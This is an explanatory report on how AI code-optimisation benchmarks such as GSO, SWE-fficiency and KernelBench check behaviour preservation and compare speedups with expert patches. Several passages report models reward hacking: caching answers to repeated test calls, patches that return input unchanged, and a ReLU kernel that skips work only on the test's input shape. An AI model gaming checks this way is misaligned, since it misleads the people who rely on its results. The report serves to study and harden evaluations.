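# How benchmarks for AI code optimisation check that behaviour is preserved and compare results with expert solutions

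## What does a code optimisation benchmark contain, and how is one task scored?

A code optimisation benchmark is a set of programming tasks that measures how well a language model can improve working code. In nearly all of these benchmarks, the goal is to make the code faster. The model receives correct but slow software and returns a rewritten version. A program called the harness applies the rewrite, checks that the software still behaves as before, times it, and usually compares the speedup with a human expert's on the same code. The tasks range from short contest programs to changes in NumPy and pandas, Python libraries widely used in scientific computing and data analysis.

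*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A C++ program adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, so its running time grows with N. The faster version prints N(N+1)/2 and takes the same time for any N. In a benchmark, the two programs should be functionally equivalent, meaning that they have the same observable behaviour on every permitted input. Whether they are depends on which inputs the task permits. With signed 32-bit integers, the product N(N+1) overflows from N = 46,341 onwards, while the loop still gives the right sum up to N = 65,535. A test suite that stops at N = 10,000 would not detect this difference.

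### The parts of a task

The baseline is the original code. The workload is the set of inputs and calls on which the harness measures running time. The checker, usually a batch of tests, determines whether a rewrite counts as equivalent to the baseline. The reference solution is an optimised version, usually written by a human expert, that sets the standard for good speed. Papers also call it the gold patch or expert patch. The candidate is the model's rewrite.

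A task also needs the files and software to run the same way each time. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 498 tasks built from past speed improvements to nine Python libraries. Each task includes the starting version of the code, the expert's patch, a workload script, commands for rebuilding and testing, and a container (a packaged copy of the operating system and libraries). The model receives the code and the workload, but not the expert's patch or the list of tests used to judge its solution.

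Workloads can be very short. One times the SciPy routine that fits a Maxwell distribution to 100,000 random numbers drawn from that distribution. A setup function draws the numbers beforehand, so the measured time covers only the fit.

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, put the workload and the checker in one script. Their sample script builds an array from the lines of a Project Gutenberg book and 1,000 random strings, then times three rounds of text replacement in NumPy. A run on trusted code saves the shape of the resulting array and its first five strings, and the script later asserts that the candidate's result matches them. A candidate that garbled only the sixth string would therefore pass this check. The *GSO* entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's catalogue of AI benchmarks reproduces the prompt, which tells the model to keep the repository functionally equivalent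 and to avoid tuning for the inputs shown. The checker enforces these instructions only as far as its tests exercise them.

### One candidate, step by step

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds on the workload, the reference solution 2 seconds and the candidate 4 seconds.

The harness first applies the candidate, which is normally a patch (a list of line edits). Weaker models often produce patches that don't apply. In *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for a patch in a single pass, and DeepSeek-V3's patches applied cleanly in 48% of tasks, compared with 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The harness then builds the code. Python code needs little building, but about 60% of GSO's tasks call for edits in other languages, and a change to NumPy's C code means recompiling. Then the checker runs, and in the repository benchmarks the candidate fails if it fails any test.

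Timing counts only at this stage. The harness runs the workload on the old and new code under the same conditions. He et al. time the old code again at every evaluation, even though they have earlier timings, because differences in the environment could otherwise look like a speedup.

Two divisions give the result:

- speedup = baseline time ÷ new time, which is 10/2 = 5 for the reference solution and 10/4 = 2.5 for the candidate
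- speedup ratio = candidate's speedup ÷ reference solution's speedup, which is 2.5/5 = 0.5

A ratio of 1 means the candidate is as fast as the expert's solution. On a single workload the baseline time cancels out, since (10/4)/(10/2) = 2/4, so the ratio is the reference solution's time divided by the candidate's. Shetty and colleagues compute it this way. They compare with the expert on the same machine because raw speedups over the baseline varied considerably between the machines they tried.

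The score for a ratio of 0.5 depends on the benchmark's scoring rule. To pass in GSO, a candidate must reach 95% of the expert's speed, which here means finishing in about 2.1 seconds (2/0.95). At 4 seconds it fails and scores zero, the same as a candidate that crashed. In SWE-fficiency the ratio itself is the score, so the candidate gets half credit. Ma and colleagues chose a proportional score partly because it keeps rising after a candidate matches the expert. A candidate that finished in 1 second would score 2, whereas under a pass mark it would count as one more pass. An advantage of a pass mark is that half-finished optimisations can't add up to a good score.

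A model's speedup can be smaller or larger than the expert's. In one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow data conversion, which sped up a comparison on a particular kind of array by a factor of 20.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path that helped only when the result had no missing values, and its speedup was 2.3, about 0.11 times the expert's. In another task, which involved converting a pandas series into a dictionary, GPT-5 mini's speedup was 1.98 and the expert's was 1.38, a ratio of about 1.43.

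SWE-fficiency scores a candidate rejected for breaking tests as though it had left the code unchanged. Its speedup counts as 1, so in the worked example it would score 1/5 = 0.2. A correct candidate that slowed the code to 20 seconds would have a speedup of 0.5 and score 0.5/5 = 0.1, which is lower than the broken candidate's score. The harness finally combines the scores of all tasks into one number, and the formula it uses can change which model ranks higher.

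### How this differs from fixing bugs

*SWE-bench* (2023), the best-known benchmark for fixing bugs, contains 2,294 problems from GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories. Its harness runs fail-to-pass tests, which fail because of the bug and must pass after the repair, and pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and must keep passing. An attempt fails if any test in either group fails, according to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026).

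An optimisation task has no fail-to-pass tests, because the code is already correct. Every test is a pass-to-pass test, and all existing behaviour must be preserved. A candidate that changes nothing therefore passes every test. In bug fixing, a newly passing test is evidence that the model did the job, but in optimisation the tests can only rule out candidates, so success has to be measured by running time.

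In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that tests either pass or fail, usually with the same result each time, while running times vary with processor scheduling, cache state and competition for memory.

The tests also have to check larger changes. The median expert change in GSO edits 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench, and a larger change can introduce errors in more places. Models do break code while optimising it. On SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues found that candidates from Claude 4.5 Opus failed the tests in 9% of tasks and those from GPT-5 mini in 45%.

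### Four families of benchmark

**Standalone functions and programs.** An early example is PIE (Performance-Improving Edits), the 2023 dataset behind the sum-to-N program. Shypula and colleagues took C++ contest entries and paired each slower program with a later version by the same programmer that ran more than 10% faster. The test set has 978 pairs from 41 problems, with a median of 104 test cases per problem, and a wrong or slower candidate receives a speedup of 1. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 further on such pairs, and with eight attempts per program it averaged a speedup of 6.86, compared with 3.66 for the human rewrites. Each human rewrite, however, is just one contestant's improvement on an old entry. When the comparison used the fastest entry submitted for each problem, and the model had more attempts, its lead shrank to 9.64 against 9.56.

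Researchers still use PIE, but in different forms. *PerfCoder* (2025) checks each program on 20 test cases. *ECO* (2025) keeps 255 programs with 10 test cases each, because the programs in the original set are spread very unevenly across its 41 problems. Speedups are therefore not directly comparable across papers that cite PIE.

**Library routines.** AlgoTune has 154 tasks, including gzip compression, AES encryption and singular value decomposition. According to Epoch AI, the model edits, runs and profiles its code within a fixed budget, and the harness keeps the fastest version that passes held-out tests. The baseline is code from established libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn. This code is also the reference solution, so a score of 1 means the model matched the reference but did not improve on the baseline.

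GSO (102 tasks), SWE-Perf (140) and SWE-fficiency (498) use whole repositories, with tasks based on changes that developers made to real projects. The model has to find the slow code among hundreds of files, with a different amount of help in each benchmark. In GSO, it sees one performance test and is evaluated on further ones. SWE-Perf names the functions to speed up, and its harness uses the repository's own unit tests both to check behaviour and to measure time. SWE-fficiency supplies a slow workload and leaves the model to find the bottleneck and the relevant tests. Most tasks in all three come from Python libraries, while *CppPerf* (2026) contains 347 patches from 42 C++ projects.

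A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation in parallel on a graphics processor. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks in PyTorch, a machine-learning library: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. The checker compares the output of the AI-written code with PyTorch's on five random inputs. The benchmark has no expert-written reference solutions, partly because users will run it on many kinds of hardware, so it compares the code's speed with that of the PyTorch baseline.

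PyTorch is harder to beat on some tasks than on others. For a single matrix multiplication, it calls code that specialists have tuned for years, while many of the longer tasks have no hand-written kernel. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter successor, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed on the problems it solved.

The candidate from the worked example would earn quite different numbers across these benchmarks:

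| Scoring rule | Correct candidate, 4 s | Candidate that fails the checker |
|---|---|---|
| PIE: speedup | 2.5 | 1 |
| GSO: at least 95% of expert speed | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-Perf: share of running time removed | at most 0.6 | 0 |
| SWE-fficiency: speedup ratio | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| KernelBench: faster than the baseline | 1 | 0 |

SWE-Perf's figure is "at most" 0.6 because its harness counts only the part of a gain that survives a statistical test. SWE-Perf reports the expert's gain alongside the model's instead of dividing one by the other. The average gain is 10.85% for the experts and 2.26% for the best system tested. The choice of unit affects how large the gap looks. In the worked example, the expert removes 80% of the running time and the candidate removes 60%, which is three quarters as much, but the candidate's code takes twice as long to run as the expert's.

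### Why the scores matter

People outside the benchmark teams rely on these scores. Chen and colleagues observe that people increasingly treat leaderboard scores as evidence of progress in coding agents, and Epoch AI includes GSO among the benchmarks it follows. An error in a harness can therefore mislead people about what AI can do.

The same measurements can also be used to train models. Shypula and colleagues built PIE for both training and testing. In one of their methods, they tagged each training program from 1 to 10 by how close it came to the best known speed, then prompted the model for a 10. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that speedup thresholds below 1 are useful for training, since matching even part of PyTorch's speed has some value. When a score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. The model can therefore learn to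 produce broken code that the checker misses, or work that the timer doesn't count. A candidate that raises the score without the general improvement the task asks for is called a shortcut, or reward hack.

Models already find such gaps without any training on the benchmark. While Shetty and colleagues were preparing GSO, their tests called a function repeatedly with the same arguments to get steadier timings. Models wrote patches that stored the first answer and returned it on every later call, so the team had to rewrite the tests. Shetty and Jain (2025) later reported that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO were reward hacks that the correctness tests did not catch.

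## How do benchmarks test that rewritten code still behaves the same?

Testing functional equivalence requires defining which behaviour counts as observable and which inputs the task permits. Most benchmarks define both through their tests, so rewritten code can pass even if it behaves differently on inputs the tests don't run or in ways they don't compare.

Consider a Python function that removes duplicates from a list. The baseline keeps each item that it has not already kept, which takes time proportional to the square of the list's length when most items differ. The candidate is much faster on long lists:

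```python
def unique(items):              # baseline
    kept = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in kept:
            kept.append(x)
    return kept

def unique(items):              # candidate
    return list(set(items))
```

The baseline and the candidate both return [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 2, 3], so a test with that input passes. For [3, 1, 2], the baseline returns [3, 1, 2], but the candidate returns [1, 2, 3] in the standard Python interpreter, because a set does not preserve insertion order. If the items are strings, the candidate's output order can change from one run to the next.

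Whether this is a bug depends on the function's specification. If callers want the distinct items in any order, the two versions are equivalent, and a test that requires the original order would reject a valid optimisation. If order matters, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` is fast and preserves it. However, the baseline turns `[[1], [1]]` into `[[1]]`, while this version raises an error because Python can't use a list as a dictionary key. It is equivalent to the baseline only if such inputs are not permitted.

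Order is one of several things besides the values themselves on which callers may depend:

- the type of the result, such as a list or a tuple, or 32-bit or 64-bit numbers
- exceptions, including which error an invalid input raises
- side effects, such as writing a file, printing text, changing a global setting or modifying the list that the caller passed in

The equivalence check must exclude running time, since otherwise no optimisation would be equivalent to its baseline. For numerical code, a benchmark must also specify how close two results have to be to count as the same.

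### Why tests can refute equivalence but not establish it

No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1951, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs do. A direct proof starts with a baseline program that always finishes and any other program P. A second version of the baseline silently runs P first and then continues as before, so the two versions are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair of programs would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

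The theorem rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular pair is equivalent, or to run both programs on every input when there are few enough. A computer can run a function on all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, but not on the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations of two 64-bit integers.

Tests can prove that two programs are not equivalent by finding one input on which their outputs differ, but even agreement on a million inputs does not rule out a difference on another. Tests can establish only a weaker relation. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) calls two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if the repository's test suite gives the same passes and failures for both. When a repository benchmark reports that a candidate is correct, "correct" has a similar meaning, which depends on which tests the harness runs.

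To expose a fault, a test must run the changed code on an input where the behaviour differs and compare the part of the behaviour that differs. A test that gives the duplicate remover [3, 1, 2] but sorts both results before comparing them will miss a change in order. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening the tests in bug-fixing benchmarks, uses a language model to find such gaps. The model plants subtle faults in the expert's patch and keeps the faulty versions that still pass the original tests. If a version passes although its behaviour has changed, the tests have a gap, even if they execute every line of the patch.

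### Where three repository benchmarks get their tests

For small functions, the benchmark can supply a list of inputs and expected outputs. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury, four benchmarks of efficient Python functions, do this. The harness times a function only if it passes every test case. A library such as NumPy has no such list for each internal change, so repository benchmarks need either new tests or a selection of tests that developers have already written.

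For GSO, Shetty and colleagues had a language model write the tests. The model received an expert's commit (a recorded change to the code), the files the commit changed, any related discussion and the public functions that lead to the changed code. It then wrote scripts that run realistic workloads and check that the outputs match. The team's pipeline ran each script on the code before and after the commit, and kept the commit only if the outputs agreed and several tests ran substantially faster. Giving the model the context of the commit raised the share of commits kept from 32.5% to 43.3%.

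*PerfAgent* (2026), which describes a system for optimising whole repositories, explains that the tests hidden from the model call the target function in a variety of ways and check both correctness and speed. This variety exposes some solutions that work only for certain inputs. For NumPy's `ljust`, which pads strings to a given width, o4-mini wrote a fast path that handled only arrays of matching shape, and it failed the hidden tests.

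Some assertions are stricter than others. The string-replacement script described earlier compares the array's shape and its first five entries, while a test of NumPy's in-place addition and subtraction compares the shape, the data type, the total and the individual elements. Shetty and colleagues found that some generated tests missed edge cases or covered only a small part of the input space, so they either added tests with more varied inputs or dropped the task.

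The design of the tests can leave some behaviour unchecked. Each task's tests concentrate on the function that the expert made faster, so they may never call other functions that share the edited code. Because the tests have to show a measurable speedup, they favour large, ordinary inputs over empty arrays and invalid arguments. The checks can also be too strict or too fragile. When Chen and colleagues replayed the 102 expert patches on four types of cloud machine, one patch failed the functional-equivalence check for its own task.

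For **SWE-Perf**, He and colleagues instead used unit tests written by the repositories' developers. They ran all the tests on the code before and after each expert's pull request (a change submitted for maintainers to review). They kept a test only if it passed on both versions, executed code that the expert had changed and became clearly faster. The first screening required the test's running time to fall by more than 30%. A later check used 20 repetitions and required a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. They also excluded tests that the pull request itself had modified.

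This leaves an average of 8.1 tests per task, and the benchmark uses only these to check whether a candidate is correct. The number is small partly because full test suites can take a long time to run. The xarray library averages more than 220,000 test cases per version, and running them all can take over an hour on one processor core.

The speed requirement suits a timing test, but it also determines which behaviour the harness checks. Suppose an expert speeds up a function that reads long data files. A test that reads a long file gets faster and stays in the set. A test that checks that a malformed file raises the right error calls the same function but finishes almost at once on both versions, so it drops out. A candidate that no longer raises the error could then pass. He and colleagues were aware that a model might preserve only the behaviour that the tests exercise, which they call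 "functional pruning", so they withhold the unit tests from the model to discourage it.

**SWE-fficiency.** Ma and colleagues separate timing from correctness. A workload script written by hand measures the speed, and existing unit tests check behaviour, so a test doesn't have to become faster to qualify. The team first discarded pull requests that changed any tests, since such changes often accompany new behaviour. It then selected tests in five steps:

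1. Read off the lines that the expert changed. Where the expert only deleted code, use the lines around the deletion.
2. Run the whole test suite under coverage.py, a tool that records which lines each test executes.
3. Follow the names in each test file to the functions and classes they refer to, using the code-analysis library jedi. This finds tests that reach the edited code indirectly, including through thin layers of compiled code.
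4. Remove lines that Python executes merely when it loads a file, such as the first line of a function definition. Otherwise a test could appear to cover a function that it never calls.
5. Keep every test whose remaining lines, or the code found in step 3, overlap with the expert's edit.

The team then ran the correctness tests ten times and removed any that passed only some of the time. The median task has 7,723 covering tests, and about 74% of tasks have more than 1,000. The checks are less varied than these numbers suggest, because thousands of tests can run the same helper function with similar inputs.

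| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the tests | language model | repository's developers | repository's developers |
| Condition for using a test | same output and faster after the expert's commit | passes on both versions, runs the expert's edit and gets faster | reaches the expert's edit |
| Tests per task | several | 8.1 (mean) | 7,723 (median) |
| Same tests used for timing | yes | yes | no |
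| Example of a fault that can pass | wrong values in a part of the output that the script doesn't compare | missing error that only a quick test would reveal | damage to a function that the expert didn't edit |

Many patches fail even imperfect tests. *SWE-Opt* (2026), another repository benchmark, provides models with the relevant files and requires a patch in one attempt. Depending on the model, 30.4% to 97.1% of the patches apply, but only 18.6% to 79.4% preserve correct behaviour.

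The rejection rate also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-Perf, Claude 3.7 Sonnet using the OpenHands agent software produced patches that applied in 88% of tasks and passed the tests in 78%, so in about 10% of tasks the patch applied but failed the tests. On SWE-fficiency, the same combination failed the tests in 35% of tasks. The larger test sets may explain only part of this gap, because the tasks also differ.

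### When the candidate edits different code from the expert

The harness selects tests that run the code changed by the expert, then uses the same tests for every candidate. Ma and colleagues justify this selection by pointing out that a test can't reveal a fault in code it never executes. That is a good reason to leave out tests that don't reach an edit, but a candidate may change code that the expert didn't, and the selected tests may not run it.

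Suppose a slow function, A, calls a helper, B, which function C also uses. The expert rewrites A. The candidate rewrites B, and its version is correct for the inputs that A supplies but wrong for some that C supplies. The harness runs only the tests that execute A, and the candidate passes them. The tests of C would fail, but the harness doesn't run them because they never execute A.

Models often edit different functions from those the expert edited. Ma and colleagues traced the expert's speedup to individual functions and found that more than 68% of it came from functions the model had not touched. They also saw candidate patches replace NumPy's `arange` for an entire module, or make the pandas method `groupby.apply` return its input table unchanged. These changes passed the timing workload but broke unrelated code that called the same functions.

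GSO and SWE-Perf have the same weakness because they build their checks around the expert's change. A harness could reduce it by reselecting tests for each candidate, based on the lines that either the candidate or the expert edited. If the benchmark had stored coverage data for the full test suite, the harness could look those tests up. Running them would still take extra time, and the result would still depend on what the developers had chosen to test.

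### How many faults existing tests miss

In differential fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, which replace a fixed test suite. The harness runs the baseline and the candidate on each input, and any difference in output counts against the candidate. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used this method in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to estimate how often rewrites that change a program's behaviour still pass ordinary tests.

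The study used 364 Python problems from three widely used collections: all 164 in HumanEval, and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. Six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5-Coder, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) rewrote each reference program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, giving 4,368 rewrites. Both prompts told the models to return the program unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

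The inputs had to be ones that the programs were meant to handle. For an earlier study, GPT-4 had inferred constraints such as the type of each argument and the relations between arguments, and people had checked them. A fuzzer called Atheris then generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. Dristi and Dwyer call their measure Eq@DFuzz. For an original program C, a rewrite C′ and a set of generated inputs I:

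- Eq@DFuzz(C, C′) = 1 if C(i) = C′(i) for every input i in I
- Eq@DFuzz(C, C′) = 0 otherwise

A single mismatch is enough for a score of 0. After removing rewrites that timed out or did not compile, the authors analysed 3,538. The fuzzer found a difference in 933 of these, or 26%. The share was lowest for GPT-4o and highest for Codestral:

| Model | Rewrites that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |
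| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 22.0% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| Codestral | 35.1% |

Rewriting broke complete programs in APPS 32% of the time, compared with 25% for single functions in MBPP and 22% for those in HumanEval. Overall, optimising and simplifying each broke the code about 26% of the time, but the models differed. GPT-4o broke HumanEval functions in 20% of its optimisations and 9% of its simplifications, while Olmo-3 did slightly better when optimising than when simplifying.

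Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (21.65%) passed all of the collections' own tests. Those 202 are 5.7% of all the rewrites analysed. If every rewrite on which the fuzzer found no difference also passed the tests, the tests accepted 2,807 rewrites, and about 7% of those were faulty. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against confusing the share of faults that tests miss with a failure rate over all rewrites.

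Benchmarks with more tests per problem did not miss a smaller share of faulty rewrites. APPS averages 21.2 tests per problem, and its tests missed 22.4% of the faulty rewrites. MBPP averages 3.0 tests and missed 21.7%, while HumanEval averages 7.7 and missed 20.7%. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests may repeat similar execution paths. The programs in APPS are also more complex, so they may need more tests to reach the same level of detection.

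The percentages for individual models are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and CodeLlama from 2023, and none of the six was a leading model by the time the study appeared. The finding about tests depends less on the models' age, but it could still change with newer models. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, and those that remained could be easier or harder for the tests to catch.

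The programs are also small and written in Python. Dristi and Dwyer suspect the problem is worse in large codebases, because the error rate rose on harder problems, but they did not test this. Large libraries also have much bigger test suites than MBPP.

The count also depends on the inferred input constraints and on which rewrites are excluded. Constraints that are too loose can lead the fuzzer to penalise a rewrite for its behaviour on inputs that the original was never meant to handle, while constraints that are too tight hide real faults. The 830 excluded rewrites are 19% of the total. Any harness would reject code that doesn't compile, but a rewrite that times out may have entered an endless loop on an input that the original handles, which is a change in behaviour. The survey similarly says that results for code that compiles and runs should not be treated as results for every attempt.

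### What a thousand agreeing inputs show

If two programs agree on n independent test inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 3/n of all the inputs the generator might produce. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the programs disagree on a fraction p of those inputs, the chance that all n tests agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

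For 1,000 inputs the limit is 0.3%, and for 2,000 it is 0.15%. At a rate of 0.15%, a function called a million times a day would still give a different result from the original code 1,500 times a day, assuming that real calls resemble the generated ones.

That assumption is the main weakness, because the limit doesn't cover inputs that the generator never produces. The sum-to-N programs described at the start of the report differ once N reaches 46,341. If a generator draws N evenly from 1 to 65,535, about 29% of its inputs expose the fault, and a test with ten inputs finds it 97% of the time. If the generator stops at 10,000, even a million tests can't reveal the fault.

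Random inputs can miss rare failures even when they are drawn from the right range. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) observes that it is easy to write a small program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach. If a candidate fails on only one 32-bit integer, 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random have about a one in two million chance of including it, even though that integer might be zero, which real callers use often.

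The rule also requires independent inputs. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they keep inputs that reach new code and vary them. This helps them find rare branches but makes each input depend on earlier ones, so 3/n is only a rough guide. Unit tests are not a random sample, so passing 7,723 of them does not establish a failure rate below 3/7,723.

*STADS* (2018) offers an estimate better suited to fuzzing. It adapts a method from ecology, where researchers use the species they have recorded to estimate how many they have yet to see. *STADS* treats paths through the program as species and estimates the chance that the next input will follow a new one. In one example, this chance had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. The estimate is useful for faults that come with a new path, but a path that has already been tested can still give a wrong result for some values. For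 example, the formula N(N+1)/2 has no branches, so an input that causes an overflow follows the same path as one that doesn't.

### Using the baseline to supply the right answers

Software testers often struggle to work out what the correct output should be. This is easier in optimisation tasks, because the baseline code is slow but presumed correct. Running it on a new input gives the expected output, so test writers only have to supply the input.

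Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, use this to repair faulty candidates. Their method, anchor verification, has three stages:

1. A language model explains what the slow program does and proposes test inputs, including boundary cases.
2. The slow program runs on those inputs and its outputs become the expected results. Inputs in the wrong format drop out.
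3. The optimised program runs on the same inputs. If it fails, the model receives the error and revises the program.

A version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained to optimise C++ programs produced code that passed the benchmark's tests 61.55% of the time. One round of repair with DeepSeek-V3 raised this to 74.54%, and five rounds raised it to 79.24%. The average speedup also rose in the first round, from 5.22 to 6.08, because the benchmark doesn't count speedups from incorrect programs.

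A further experiment tested how much running the slow program helps. The model again proposed the inputs, but it predicted the outputs by reading the program. About 16% of the predictions were wrong, and one round of repair reached only 70.86%. A wrong expected output can lead the model to change code that was already correct.

Even after five rounds, a fifth of the programs were incorrect. Running the baseline gives reliable answers only for the inputs someone thought to try. Its answers also include its bugs, so a candidate that fixes one will fail the comparison. That is right under a strict definition of equivalence but may not be what a maintainer wants. If the baseline's output varies from run to run, for instance because it uses random numbers, the harness has to control that variation before comparing outputs.

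*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) combines the same idea with fuzzing and automates the hardest manual step, describing the permitted inputs. Fuzzers produce raw bytes, most of which would be meaningless to the program under test, so a language model writes a generator that turns the bytes into valid inputs. For a binary search, which looks up a number in a sorted list, the generator builds a sorted list and picks a target that is only sometimes in the list.

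The tool checks that the generator compiles, that it can handle 100 random byte strings, and that the reference program finishes normally on the resulting inputs. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The fuzzer then runs both programs, favouring inputs that reach new code in either one. By default it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The similarity score is the fraction of inputs on which the two programs have the same outcome, and the programs count as equivalent only if the score is 1.

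Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, using large existing test suites as the standard for equivalence. In half the pairs, one program was a copy of the other with a single small change, and DIFUZZI identified all the non-equivalent pairs among these. In the other half, a person or a model had written the second program separately, and DIFUZZI identified 92% of the non-equivalent pairs. The best of three language models that judged equivalence by reading the code identified 82%. DIFUZZI's counterexamples are certain to be real because it runs both programs on them. On the separately written programs, only 11% of the counterexamples that Qwen 2.5 Coder proposed were genuine.

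In the remaining 8%, the test suites found a difference that the fuzzer missed, even though the fuzzer's inputs reached an average of 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs and 99% in the Java ones. This is a reason for a harness to run both fuzzing and existing tests.

DIFUZZI defines behaviour narrowly. It compares return values or printed output and ignores changes to files and global state. It also treats two programs as agreeing if both fail, so a candidate can raise a different error from the reference program without this counting as a difference. Error handling is rarely tested anyway, because the generator is meant to produce inputs that the reference program accepts. Only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made the reference program fail.

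It also needs self-contained programs, which rules out a typical change deep inside pandas. *DiffTestGen* (2026) brings differential testing to changes in larger projects. It traces which functions call which, and uses the project's documentation to find public functions that lead to the edited code. A language model then writes tests that call those functions. After each round, the tool reports how much of the changed code the tests have reached in the old and new versions combined, and the model tries to reach the rest. Counting both versions matters for optimisation because a candidate may delete a special case, which then exists only in the old code. Since the tests start from the candidate's own change, they could also cover edited functions that the expert left alone. But they don't establish which differences matter, so a harness would still need a rule for deciding whether a new ordering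 or error message breaks the task.

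## How is equivalence judged when outputs need only be close?

Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzer counts any difference in output as a failure. That rule is too strict for much numerical code, because a correct optimisation can change the last digits of a result. Benchmarks for GPU kernels therefore accept outputs that differ from the baseline's by no more than a set tolerance. The tolerance has to be loose enough to pass correct kernels but tight enough to catch wrong ones.

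### Why correct code can give different numbers

Floating-point numbers, which computers use for most numerical work, keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format, fp32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432 it can represent only even whole numbers, so the order of an addition matters:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, because rounding discards each 1 in turn
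- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of additions can change the result. A GPU kernel often adds in a different order from the baseline because it splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, a sum of a million fp32 numbers typically has a rounding error of about 0.012%, and the error can reach about 0.06% over a chain of such steps.

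Optimisations can also use lower precision. The 16-bit format fp16 keeps 11 binary digits. If a kernel adds up ones in fp16, the total stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds down. Another 16-bit format, bf16, covers a wider range of values but keeps only 8 digits. A well-written kernel may multiply 16-bit numbers for speed but keeps the running total in fp32.

The usual acceptance test, which PyTorch provides as a function called allclose, compares each value a in the candidate's output with the corresponding value b in the baseline's:

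|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. If both are 0.01, a value that should be 100 may be off by 1.01, and a value that should be 0 may be off by 0.01. Without the absolute tolerance, the allowance would shrink towards zero as b did, and outputs with harmless rounding errors would fail.

### KernelBench's check and the softmax problem

Ouyang and colleagues' KernelBench tests each candidate on five random inputs, all with the shape and precision the task prescribes. The absolute and relative tolerances were both originally 0.01. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal note in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) that the newer code uses 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for 16-bit formats. A candidate that passes can count towards fast_p, the share of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch.

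One of the tasks is softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into positive numbers adding up to 1. Each row in the task has 393,216 numbers, so the average correct output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. Suppose a candidate does no work and returns 0 everywhere. For a typical element the test becomes

0.0000025 ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.0000025

and the candidate passes, with an error 4,000 times smaller than the allowance. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, confirmed that an all-zero output passes every official trial. More random inputs would not help, since the correct outputs always have the same average.

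Agarwal and colleagues found this weakness in their own results. They ran 60 of the single-operation tasks in bf16, and an output of zeros passes four of them and would pass two even at the fp32 tolerance of 0.0001. One AI-written kernel applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs were on average 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, and the kernel passed with a speedup of 1.741. For two days the team thought it was their best result. Another kernel wrote just 0.3% of its output and was credited with a speedup of 283. They investigated it only because no kernel could have moved the required data so quickly.

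The range of the test inputs can also hide errors. In the versions that later audits examined, the inputs are typically spread evenly between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone, so it changes nothing on these inputs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged if the shape matched the test's and computed ReLU for any other shape. Skipping the computation gave a 374-fold speedup.

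### How many planted faults pass

Mutation analysis plants many small faults in correct code, as SWE-ABS does, and scores a set of tests by the share of faults the tests detect. Du and colleagues applied this method to KernelBench's check. They had a language model write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programming, for 188 tasks and kept only those that matched PyTorch's output. They then used fixed rules to turn these kernels into 10,303 altered versions.

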